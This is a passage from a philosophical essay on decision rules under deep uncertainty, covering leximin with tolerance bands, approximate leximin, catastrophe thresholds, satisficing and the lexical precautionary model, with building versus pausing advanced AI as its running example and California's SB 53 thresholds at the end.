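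With all three policies available, the least bad worst case is −92. The rule admits policies with worst cases down to −97, so both pauses qualify and building now does not. The short pause then wins with −40 against the other pause's −60. This version also prevents the slow decline in the car example, because the selected worst case is never more than five points below the best available.

But the choice now depends on policies that nobody chooses. If the long pause is no longer available, the least bad worst case is −96, and worst cases down to −101 count as tied with it. Building now then qualifies and beats the short pause, −20 to −40. Removing the long pause therefore changes the choice from the short pause to building now, which again violates Maskin's consistency requirement. It also means that someone who wants the short pause could get it chosen by proposing the long pause as well.

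Adding an option can switch the choice from one old option to another only if the new winner has a better worst case than the previous one. This is because a new option can raise the cut-off but never lower it, so the choice switches only when the previous winner falls below the cut-off and the new winner does not. A person who cares most about worst cases may have little objection to this. But if the second-worst outcomes matter enough to break ties, it is hard to see why they should matter less because someone has proposed a third policy.

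### Sorting worst cases into bins

Another repair is to fix the groups in advance. Suppose we divide the scale into bins five points wide, so that one bin runs from −100 up to but not including −95, and the next from −95 up to but not including −90. Worst cases in the same bin count as tied, and any worst case in a higher bin ranks above any in a lower one.

Building now (−100) and the short pause (−96) share a bin, and the long pause (−92) is in the next one up, so the long pause ranks first. Building now ranks above the short pause because its second-worst outcome is better. The ranking doesn't go in a circle, because two outcomes that share a bin with a third also share it with each other. Removing a policy doesn't change the order of the others.

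The drawback is a sharp jump at the edge of each band. Worst cases of −100 and −95.01 count as tied although they are almost five points apart, while −95.01 and −95 count as different although they are a hundredth of a point apart. The bands were supposed to remove this kind of sensitivity to small differences. A catastrophe threshold is a single edge of this kind, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson has posed a trilemma for rules that rely on such a threshold.

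The choice can also depend on where the bin edges are. If we move them down by one point, to −101, −96 and −91, the two pauses share a bin and the short pause wins. Across all possible positions of five-point bins, the long pause wins in four-fifths and the short pause in one-fifth. The option of building now never wins, because its worst case is eight points from the long pause's and no five-point bin can hold both. In the running example, an edge falls between −100 and −99 for a fifth of the possible positions, and then Pause wins by one point, as before. Wider bins make this less likely but can't rule it out.

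The edges of the bins would be less arbitrary if they marked a real difference, such as whether anyone survives the disaster. But the bins would then have unequal widths, and the reason for them would be unrelated to treating small differences as ties.

### Giving small differences less weight

A softer rule could give small differences little weight instead of none. Tversky studied rules like this, which compare two options position by position, apply an increasing function to each difference and add up the results. A band is close to an extreme case where the function is flat for small differences and then jumps. Tversky proved that with three or more positions, such a rule is transitive only if all the functions are linear, which means a point counts the same in a small difference as in a large one. Softening the band therefore doesn't make the rule transitive.

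If the functions are linear, the rule is a weighted sum of the outcomes, which can give the worst case extra weight but not absolute priority. In the three-policy example, each step towards a longer pause gains four points in the worst case and loses twenty in the second-worst. The long pause therefore wins if the worst case has more than five times the weight of the second-worst, and building now wins if it has less. In the running example, Pause wins only if that ratio is more than forty to one. The rule's preferences never form a cycle, and its choice between two policies doesn't depend on which others are proposed.

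A weighted sum may also be closer to what people want from a band. With a band of 5, a government would accept a worst case 4.9 points worse in return for a second-worst outcome only 5.1 points better. But it would refuse a worst case 5.1 points worse, even if the second-worst outcome became a thousand points better. Someone who thinks a forty-point gain is worth a one-point loss has a view about the exchange rate between the two, which a band can't represent.

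### How wide should the band be?

Exact leximin uses only the order of the outcomes, but a band also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If we multiply every score in the running example by ten, the worst cases become −1,000 and −990. They are now ten points apart, so a band of 5 selects Pause instead of Build. Rescaling the scores is sure to leave the choice unchanged only if we multiply the band by ten as well. So $\varepsilon$ needs a unit, such as deaths or years of life, and a difference of one unit has to mean the same everywhere on the scale.

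Treating differences within a band as ties weakens the case for leximin. Maskin's proof requires that only the order of the outcomes count, and a rule with a band violates that requirement. Someone who adopts a band because two catastrophes are close can no longer rely on the proof or say that leximin avoids hard questions about how much worse one catastrophe is than another.

Choosing a unit doesn't settle how wide the band should be, because whether a gap is small depends on what we compare it with, as it did for the gap between immediate death and forty more years of life. If the band is meant to allow for measurement error, we can at least set its width by estimating how far off the difference between two scores might be. But the band should then shrink as research improves, so a study that changed neither worst case could still change the choice.

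One possible unit of utility is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect, which *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* discusses. If we count each such step as one unit, a person's utility function becomes almost unique, and we can compare the utilities of different people. This might work for coffee, because people can taste two cups and report whether they notice a difference, but they can't compare two extinctions by experiencing both.

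According to Weber's law, a rule about perception from 1834, the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. A band for ties that followed this pattern would grow with the catastrophe. A 5% band would treat disasters that kill 1,000 and 950 people as tied, ignoring 50 deaths. It would also treat disasters that kill 8 billion and 7.6 billion as tied, ignoring 400 million deaths. People may perceive large numbers this way, but a death does not matter less because more people die alongside the victim.

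### Approximate leximin in computer science

Computer scientists use leximin to divide resources fairly, starting with the share of the worst-off person. Computers can often solve these problems only approximately, so researchers have had to decide when a solution is close enough to leximin.

*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small error can make an exact method fail. Two people share one unit of a good, and the leximin solution gives each of them 0.5. A common algorithm first finds the largest amount that everyone can have, then looks for people who can't get more than this without pushing someone else below it. It fixes their shares and repeats these steps for everyone else. If the first step returns 0.49 instead of 0.5, either person could have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm finds nobody whose share it can fix and may never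 stop.

They then consider and reject two definitions of "approximately leximin" that seem natural. Suppose the exact solution gives three people 1, 2 and 3, and we allow an error of 10%. The first definition accepts any solution that gives them at least 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7. But if the worst-off person may get 0.9, a solution of 0.9, 1,000 and 1,000 might also be available, and 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 is far below that. The second definition requires the second-worst-off person to get at least 90% of the most that is possible once the worst-off person has 0.9. In this example that minimum is 900, so the exact solution would fail because it gives the second person only 2.

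Hartman and colleagues regard the second result as a defect, because a looser version of leximin should always accept the exact solution. Someone who wants a tolerance band will disagree. In the running example, the band was meant to reject the exact leximin choice, Pause, in favour of Build. They disagree because a defender of the band treats $\varepsilon$ as a difference that shouldn't matter, whereas a computer scientist treats it as an error to put up with.

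The definition they adopt allows for errors in proportion to the amounts as well as errors of a fixed size. With only a fixed error of $\varepsilon$, option A beats option B if, for some position $k$,

$$a_i\ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i<k, \quad\text{and}\quad a_k>b_k+\varepsilon.$$

Any option that no other beats is acceptable. The only change from leximin with a band is that A must be at least as good as B in the earlier positions, not just close. This prevents cycles, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Before the earlier of the two deciding positions, A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. At that position, at least one of A's lead over B and B's lead over C exceeds $\varepsilon$ and neither is negative, so A is better than C by more than $\varepsilon$.

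With $\varepsilon=5$, the long pause beats building now, and no other policy beats another, so both pauses are acceptable and building now is not. If the long pause is no longer available, building now becomes acceptable alongside the short pause. In the running example, neither Build nor Pause beats the other, so a person may choose either. They no longer have to choose Pause because of the one-point difference, but they don't have to choose Build because of its forty-point advantage either. This is too weak for someone who wanted the band to make Build win, but it is the safest repair for someone who only wants to stop a one-point difference from settling the choice.

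Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, use a different idea of closeness, which requires each outcome of the approximate solution to be at most slightly worse than the matching outcome of the exact one. They show that even a tiny tolerance can then produce a result far from the exact solution. In a simplified version of their example, the exact solution is 0, 0 and 1, and for every small $\varepsilon$ there is an alternative of $-\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$ and 1/2. If we maximise each position in turn but allow an error of $\varepsilon$, we may accept the alternative's slightly lower worst outcome. The alternative has the better second-worst outcome, and requiring that outcome rules out the exact solution. The third outcome is then 1/2 instead of 1, however small the tolerance is.

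Which options count as close can also depend on the definition. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions on four options, with an error of 10%. The paper's own definition accepts an option if exact leximin ranks it at least as high as every rival after all the rival's outcomes are cut by 10%. The table's last column adds the rule that admits every option within the band and then compares their second-worst outcomes.

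| Outcomes | Every outcome close to the exact solution | 2023 definition | 2025 definition | Admit, then compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 100 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 9, 9, 90 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 9, 50, 50 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 8, 1,000, 1,000 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The first option is the exact leximin solution, and only the rule in the last column excludes it. So a government that announced a 10% tolerance would still not have said which options it could choose.

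These definitions and the proof that rules out circles apply to any lists of numbers, so they also apply to a single choice between policies. The guarantees about algorithms are less useful here. Hartman and colleagues show that if each step of a suitable algorithm has a fixed error of at most $\varepsilon$, the final solution is within $\varepsilon$ of leximin by their definition. This helps when a computer has to search more options than anyone could list. A government with three policies can compare them directly, but it has difficulty choosing because it doesn't know the scores.

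The results on stability don't help a defender of the band much either, because they apply to small tolerances and the defender wants a band wide enough to change the answer. Abernethy and colleagues call a set of options stable if we can get as close as we like to the exact solution by making the tolerance small enough. They prove that every convex polytope (the set of all mixtures of finitely many options) is stable, though not every convex set is. A short list of separate policies is also stable, simply because any band narrower than the smallest gap gives the same answer as exact leximin. In the running example, any band below 1 selects Pause.

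Mixtures also mean something different in a one-off choice. The 2025 paper looks for lotteries that are fair in what each person can expect to get. If a government tosses a coin between Build and Pause, the worst possible outcome is still −100, not the average of −100 and −99. Only one policy will be carried out, and there may be no later round to make up for a bad result.

### One number for each option

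Some methods in this literature give each option a single total, which rules out circles and means that adding a policy never changes the order of the others. Abernethy and colleagues study the exponential loss,

$$L_c(x)=\sum_i e^{-c x_i},$$

and select the option with the lowest total. The parameter $c$ controls how strongly bad outcomes dominate the sum. In the running example, Build wins if $c$ is below about 0.067 and Pause wins if it is higher. For any set of options with three outcomes each, the worst case of the selected option is at most about $1.1/c$ points below the best available. To keep this loss within five points, we could set $c$ at 0.22, and the rule would select Pause. The second-worst outcome has a similar guarantee, but later ones can remain far below their leximin values.

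The Hooker–Williams method also produces a single total. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, explain that it balances the welfare of the worst-off against everyone's total welfare by means of a parameter $\Delta$. (Leximax is another name for leximin here.) Anyone whose welfare is within $\Delta$ of the lowest counts as disadvantaged and gets priority. For $n$ people with welfare levels $u_i$, the lowest of which is $u_{\min}$, the total is

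$$F(u)=(n-1)\Delta+n\,u_{\min}+\sum_i\max(0,\;u_i-u_{\min}-\Delta).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, this is the ordinary sum of everyone's welfare. If it is very large, only the lowest level matters. The first term ensures that a tiny change in someone's welfare never causes a large change in the total. Chen and Hooker value $\Delta$ because it is measured in the same units as welfare and has a meaning people can discuss, whereas it is rarely clear how to choose the parameters of other methods.

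We can apply the formula to the running example by replacing people with states. With $\Delta=5$, Build scores −70 and Pause −109, the plain sums of their outcomes. With $\Delta=100$, Build scores −50 and Pause −48. The ranking switches at $\Delta=78$. A larger $\Delta$ therefore favours Pause, whereas a wider tolerance band favours Build. The effects differ because the band sets how far apart two options' worst cases can be before the difference counts, while $\Delta$ sets how far above an option's own worst case an outcome can be and still count as part of the bad end.

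Among the disadvantaged, only the exact welfare of the very worst-off affects the method's total. With $\Delta=100$, Build's second-worst outcome could rise from −20 to 0 without changing its score. Chen and Hooker try to correct this by maximising a series of functions, which settle the lowest level first, then the second-lowest, and give each later level less priority than the one before. When $\Delta$ is large enough, this gives exact leximin, so a one-point difference between worst cases can again decide the choice.

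Counting each person once is natural, but counting each state once treats the states as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary when nobody has grounds for any probabilities. Splitting a state in two would also change the totals, even if both halves led to the same outcomes. The exponential loss has the same problem. Someone who starts with worst cases out of risk aversion may have probabilities to use as weights, but someone who does so because no probabilities are credible has no basis for choosing weights.

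## Does it help to set a threshold for what counts as catastrophic?

A threshold compares each worst case with a fixed level of badness, whereas a tolerance band compares the two worst cases with each other. Someone who treats every outcome worse than that level as equally catastrophic can call the worst cases of building and pausing tied even though their scores differ. Someone else may use the threshold to approve any option whose worst case is better than that level. This is satisficing, or choosing what is good enough instead of what is best.

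### Where the threshold falls

In the running example, Build has outcomes of −100, −20 and +50, and Pause has −99, −60 and +50. Suppose an outcome counts as catastrophic if its score is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Build's catastrophic outcomes | Pause's catastrophic outcomes | Option with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −99.5 | −100 | none | Pause |
| −70 | −100 | −99 | Neither |
| −50 | −100 | −99, −60 | Build |

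The threshold favours Pause only if it lies between −100 and −99, but it favours Build anywhere between −60 and −20. Suppose someone can't decide where to set it, so they give every position from −100 to +50 equal weight and calculate the average number of catastrophes for each option. Build averages about 1.47 and Pause about 1.73. This method always ranks options by the sum of their scores, so someone this unsure about the threshold might as well skip it and add up the scores.

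Counting catastrophes also ignores how probable each one is. If the outcomes occur in the same three states in the order listed, a threshold of −50 favours Build whatever the probabilities are, because both options end in catastrophe in the first state and only Pause does in the second. But if Pause's two catastrophes occur in the states where Build avoids one, Pause has the lower chance of catastrophe if Build's one catastrophe is more probable than Pause's two together.

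A threshold of −70 puts both worst cases in the same class, so the choice must be made on other grounds. If leximin treats them as tied, it compares the second-worst outcomes and selects Build by forty points, which is what a defender of the tolerance band wanted. But the same threshold also ties −99 with −71, which ignores a difference of more than two billion deaths on the scale where −100 stands for eight billion.

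Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that a precautionary principle that considers only the threshold conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. Under this principle, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and if the two are equally likely to do so, a person may choose either. Suppose one policy carries a 2% chance of extinction in ten years and a 1% chance of extinction in thirteen, and a second policy reverses these chances. Each has a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the principle permits either, but the second is plainly better. We can avoid the conflict by letting the badness of the catastrophes break ties in their probability.

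### Good enough

"Satisficing" has more than one meaning, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?*. The economist Herbert Simon used it to mean a way of searching. For example, a house-hunter sets a standard, looks at houses one at a time and takes the first that meets it. This saves effort, but a government that already knows its options are building and pausing saves none by stopping at the first acceptable one.

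The philosopher Michael Slote made a bolder claim in 1984, that it can be right to take a satisfactory outcome even when a better one is available without any extra sacrifice. Someone selling a house may accept a large offer although they could easily get a larger one. This is much less tolerable when the outcomes are catastrophes. If the threshold is five billion deaths, a policy that risks four billion would be good enough, even if another policy risked only one billion and was no worse in any other way. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a necessary but not sufficient test of whether an option is good enough, so that people can still reject an option when another dominates it.

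Rawls relied on a threshold too, since the conditions for using maximin require the guaranteed minimum to be satisfactory and the worst outcomes of the rejected options to be intolerable. The running example meets these conditions only if the threshold falls between −100 and −99 and a worst case of −99, which on the scale of deaths means that 7.92 billion people die, counts as satisfactory.

Mogensen and Thorstad's subject is *robust* satisficing, which Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have built a method of policy analysis around this idea, for problems where nobody can settle on a probability distribution. In one early study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert generated 1,611 combinations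 of plausible values for the unknowns in a climate and energy model, and used them to compare carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of both. They looked for a policy with low regret, meaning one that never did much worse than the best policy for each combination.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard to regret, and argue for it by comparing probability distributions to voters. Their example concerns carbon policy, but it applies equally well here. Suppose 60% of the admissible distributions favour building and 40% favour pausing. If each distribution votes only for its favourite, building wins. Now suppose we split building into two versions, which get 30% each. Pausing wins with 40%, although every distribution still ranks building and pausing in the same order. If each distribution instead votes for every option that meets a fixed standard, the two versions of building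 no longer take votes from each other. Adding an option can then never make a previously losing option win. The tolerance band that considers all the options together doesn't guarantee this.

They also point out that an outcome can be a catastrophe without being much worse than the best available. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have stopped it. If building and pausing would both end in the same extinction, the regret for each would be zero, and that extinction would count as satisfactory under a standard based on regret.

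Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge a weakness in the voting argument. To say that an option is good enough under "more" distributions, we need a way to measure how large a share of them it covers, and this measure looks much like the probabilities we were assumed not to have. They reply that a set of distributions need not contain one true member. They find the objection harder to answer when we count possible futures instead, because exactly one of those will happen. They also concede that a voting method without a threshold might be better still.

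### When no option is good enough

The worst cases of both Build and Pause fall below a threshold of −70 or −50. A house-hunter who found no acceptable house could keep looking, and a government could likewise try to design a safer way of building or a less dangerous pause. That may be the most useful thing it could do, but while it looks, it has in effect chosen to build.

The government could instead lower the threshold. If it does so gradually, neither option passes until the threshold drops just below −99, where only Pause passes. The government has then in effect applied maximin, and the one-point difference again decides the choice.

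Robust satisficing gives a different answer. Mogensen and Thorstad's rule permits whichever option is good enough under the largest share of distributions. If neither option is good enough under any distribution, they tie at zero, and the rule seems to permit either, even if one is far worse than the other. People could add a further test for such cases, but when the prospects are worst, the choice would then depend on that test rather than on the threshold.

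A person who counts states instead of distributions can still rank Build and Pause when both have worst cases that fail the threshold. At a threshold of −50, Build is good enough in two of the three states and Pause in only one. Choosing the option that is good enough in more states means choosing the one that is catastrophic in fewer. If the states have probabilities, this becomes a rule to minimise the chance of catastrophe.

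### Absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe

Recent work on the precautionary principle centres on a rule of this kind. The principle has many versions. The best known, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a threat of serious or irreversible damage can justify cost-effective measures before the science is certain (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*).

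The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have proposed a precise version called the lexical utility model. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out before criticising it. The model uses two scores for each outcome. The first, $u_1$, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, $u_2$, is an ordinary utility that covers the other costs and benefits. If option $A$ leads to an outcome in each state $s_i$, then

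$$EU_1(A)=\sum_i u_1(A,s_i)\,p(s_i\mid A),\qquad EU_2(A)=\sum_i u_2(A,s_i)\,p(s_i\mid A).$$

We choose $B$ over $A$ if $EU_1(B)>EU_1(A)$, or if these are equal and $EU_2(B)>EU_2(A)$. Because $u_1$ is always −1 or 0, $EU_1$ is minus the probability of catastrophe. So we choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, and consider everything else only if the chances are exactly equal.

Calling a catastrophe infinitely bad fails to distinguish a small chance of it from a large one, as Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose three medicines would all cure a patient, but carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal reaction. If death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so a doctor may prescribe any of them. With two separate scores, the third medicine correctly ranks first.

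The lexical model obeys all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) state it in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe denies this when only the bad outcome is a catastrophe, because they will refuse the gamble however small the chance of catastrophe.

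In the running example, with the outcomes in the same three states, Pause wins under the model at a threshold of −99.5 if the first state has any chance. At −50, Build wins if the second state has any chance. At −70, the options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, so the choice depends on $u_2$. If $u_2$ is just the original score, Build wins unless the first state is more than forty times as probable as the second. Steel and Bartha call a catastrophe "terminal" if nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. If we give the worst cases the same $u_2$ because they are terminal, Build wins if the second state has any chance.

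Because the model uses probabilities, it can take into account that a temporary pause lowers the chance of disaster, which maximin ignores. In the version of Bostrom's model that starts with a 50% risk, it therefore favours the nine-year delay over an immediate launch. But if extinction at launch is the only catastrophe, the model favours never launching over any launch date. In that case it also favours extending a forty-year delay by a year, which lowers the risk from about 0.74% to about 0.67%, although some 62 million people would die of ordinary causes during that year. Stefánsson notes that when extinction is the catastrophe, the model implies Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

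The threshold helps people who cannot rank extinction against tyranny, because they can put both in the catastrophic class by comparing each with the threshold rather than with each other. If building risks extinction and pausing risks tyranny, then under the lexical model we can favour whichever policy is less likely to end in either. The circle among building quickly, pausing and building with precautions also disappears, because all three worst cases belong to the same class. However, extinction in thirteen years then gets no priority over extinction in ten. It may also be unclear whether tyranny falls below the threshold, since an outcome that is unranked against extinction may be unranked against the benchmark too. Stewart remarks that drawing such a line substantively requires strong assumptions about how far we can measure value.

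The model's defenders have adapted it to cases with several kinds of catastrophe. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) proposes minimising the expected number of catastrophes when equally bad ones can occur together. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne let people give avoiding one kind of catastrophe absolute priority over avoiding another, or trade different kinds off against each other. Someone who gave avoiding extinction absolute priority over avoiding tyranny would choose between building and pausing by the chance of extinction alone. But these options help only people who already have a ranking or a rate of exchange, and anyone who finds extinction and tyranny unranked has neither.

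### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that the lexical model must have one of three bad consequences. If the threshold is sharp, a trivial difference becomes extremely important. If it is vague, the model either permits people to choose in circles or leaves them no permissible choice.

The main example is a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its economic advisers agree on what a lockdown would cost, and its health experts agree that without one at most $x-1$ additional patients would need intensive care. The government is about to decide that avoiding the lockdown is worth the risk when another expert predicts $x$ patients, the number it has defined as catastrophic. Everyone considers this expert the least reliable in the room, and hardly anybody believes the forecast, but there is some chance that it is right. Under the lexical model,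 no economic gain could now justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the new forecast is only one patient above the previous maximum.

One reply is that $x$ might mark a real change. If hospitals can treat exactly $x-1$ patients, one more would force doctors to choose whom to treat. Stefánsson answers that even then only one patient goes without care, and the average patient's chance of being that one is $1/x$, which is very small in a modern country. That difference is sad, but it cannot explain why some benefit would justify risking an outcome with $x-1$ patients when no benefit would justify risking one with $x$.

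The other natural reply is that if $x-1$ patients is not a catastrophe, then $x$ isn't one either, so the government put the threshold in the wrong place. If we apply this reasoning at every number, no threshold is left. People who like the reply will probably say instead that the threshold is vague, so adding one patient never turns a clear non-catastrophe into a clear catastrophe.

Stefánsson then constructs a series of policies. Policy 0 leads to at most $y$ patients in intensive care, which is clearly not catastrophic. Each later policy adds one patient and enough economic gain to make up for that patient. If one patient can never turn a non-catastrophe into a catastrophe, policy 1 beats policy 0, policy 2 beats policy 1, and so on. But some policy far along the series leads to a clearly catastrophic number of patients, and policy 0 beats it, whatever the economic gain. The rankings therefore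 form a cycle, as they did with the tolerance band.

A defender could try to break the circle by saying that somewhere in the series it becomes indeterminate whether the next policy is catastrophic, and therefore indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies to choose. Stefánsson considers three answers to what a person may do at that point. If both policies are permissible, the person may still go round the circle. If neither is permissible, the person is paralysed. If it is indeterminate whether each is permissible, we still need to know how to act, and Stefánsson expects the same answers to come up again.

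The account of vagueness in terms of sharpenings helps somewhat. Each sharpening of "catastrophic" fixes a last policy that falls short of catastrophe, so a government that keeps to one sharpening can use the lexical model to rank the series without going in a circle. Stefánsson would object that the ranking of public policies should depend on what the policies are like, not on what the chooser has willed or done before. Keeping to one sharpening also brings back a sharp threshold. The government need only believe that it has to draw a line somewhere, not that the extra patient matters enormously. But it would still refuse benefits, however large, on one side of an arbitrary line and accept modest ones on the other, and the need for a line doesn't justify so large a difference in treatment.

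### The professor and the particle collider

Harms that don't come in degrees, such as human extinction, also cause trouble. Before the European laboratory CERN first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that the machine might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits that some critics brought. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right to let the experiment go ahead, but doubts that they were entitled to be completely certain it was safe. The arguments of one critic, the biochemist Otto Rössler, were almost surely mistaken, but perhaps should have slightly raised the estimated probability of disaster. If so, and if cancelling the experiment carried no such risk, the lexical model required CERN to cancel it, no matter how valuable it was.

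The usual remedy is to ignore any risk below some very small probability, which lawyers call a *de minimis* risk. But suppose the cut-off is precise and CERN's estimate was just under it. If a second professor then agreed with Rössler and pushed the estimate just over, the experiment would have to stop because of a minute change in probability. A vague cut-off leads back to the circle. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government money in exchange for a negligible chance of extinction, then more money for a slightly larger chance, and so on. The government gains from each step until it has accepted a risk that is clearly not negligible, which it would never have accepted all at once.

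One could object that every option carries some chance of extinction, as building and pausing certainly do, so the comparison with a perfectly safe alternative is unrealistic. Stefánsson replies that the lexical model then selects the option with the lower chance, however small the difference. If the chance of extinction were 10.0001% under Build and 10% under Pause, a difference of one in a million, the model would select Pause even if building would cure every disease. So the model doesn't remove the near-tie problem. A tiny difference in how probable the worst cases are can decide the choice, just as a tiny difference in how bad they are could under leximin.

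Stefánsson admits that this version of the trilemma is less surprising than the one about patients, because it follows directly from giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. Defenders of the model might accept it, but they would then have to say which policy makes extinction less likely, even if only slightly, and the published estimates of the risk from AI are not nearly precise enough for that.

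### Defending an imperfect rule

Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model as a simplification and do not rely on the claim that catastrophes really have absolute priority. In a passage that Stefánsson quotes, they argue that the model can be reasonable when people have to act but neither probabilities nor utilities are definite enough for standard decision theory. It can also be reasonable when no realistic benefit would make up for the catastrophe, even if some fantastic benefit would. Steel and Bartha add that such an approximation may produce better results than a model that needs exact probabilities. Stefánsson largely agrees, and allows that the trilemma relies on unrealistic assumptions, such as exact forecasts of patient numbers and a long series of policies that differ by one patient each.

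This defence works well when the options differ a great deal. If one policy clearly has a high chance of ending in catastrophe and another clearly has a low one, the lexical model ranks the safer policy higher without false precision, and its behaviour in strange cases doesn't matter. The defence is weak in a near-tie, because the model's verdict then depends on differences smaller than anyone can estimate, and an approximation is least reliable when two quantities are almost equal.

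Stefánsson also concedes that a sharp threshold marks a real difference for harms that are all or nothing, such as extinction, a climatic tipping point or the collapse of an ecosystem. For these, "a miss is as good as a mile". But Stefánsson grants this only for the sake of argument, because a referee objected that the badness of extinction may depend on how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree. A totalist can regard the war that left survivors with $10^{14}$ descendants, out of a possible $10^{16}$, as a loss of 99%, with no special boundary at 100%.

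If we accept survival as the boundary, its effect depends on what the two worst cases are. Extinction in ten years and extinction in thirteen fall on the same side, so they count as equally catastrophic, and this time there is a reason for the tie. Extinction and tyranny fall on opposite sides, so if only building risks extinction, the threshold favors Pause, however cruel or long-lasting the tyranny. Anyone who thinks a future full of agony would be worse than extinction should reject a threshold that ignores such futures.

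Smith's 2025 model is a later attempt to make absolute priority workable. It keeps separate scores for different kinds of value and ignores *de minimis* risks, which it defines by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This definition would suit the collider case, because one more dissenting professor might make a black hole slightly more probable without making it any more abnormal. Stefánsson had already objected to the version Smith published in 2022, arguing that its measure of abnormality is precise enough for the same problem to arise. An outcome just below the cut-off for abnormality would still have absolute priority over everything else, while a slightly more abnormal one would count for nothing.

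### Thresholds in AI law

California lawmakers have already set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, regulates developers of the most capable AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or the use of the model, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (California State Assembly analysis, September 2025) or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (United States Studies Centre, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*). An earlier draft of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to another Assembly analysis.

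A legal threshold can also specify how closely a developer's conduct must be connected to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (October 2025) compares California's law with New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Under the bill, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct, which is harder to show than a foreseeable risk. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

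The Future of Privacy Forum gives California's threshold as 50 *or more* people, while the Assembly's analysis gives it as *more than* 50. These differ only if exactly 50 people die or are seriously injured. In Stefánsson's example, a difference of one person could rule out every possible economic gain. Such a difference matters much less in California, because the law requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks but doesn't give those risks absolute priority over everything else. A sharp, somewhat arbitrary threshold does little harm when crossing it has limited consequences, and it helps that developers know where it is.

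The same threshold is useless for comparing the worst cases of building and pausing. If −100 stands for eight billion deaths, 50 deaths are less than a millionth of a point. All four negative outcomes in the running example therefore count as catastrophic, including Build's −20, which would mean 1.6 billion deaths. Build and Pause then have two catastrophic outcomes each. Raising the threshold to 100 deaths, or even to 50 million, would not change this.

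California's definition also covers only harm to which an AI model contributes. A government that used it to choose between building and pausing would count an extinction caused by AI, but not a tyranny that grew out of enforcing the pause or deaths that more advanced medicine could have prevented. Pausing would then often look better because the definition leaves out most of what could go wrong with a pause. A threshold for this choice would have to apply to harm from any source and fall somewhere among outcomes in which billions of people die or permanently lose their freedom.
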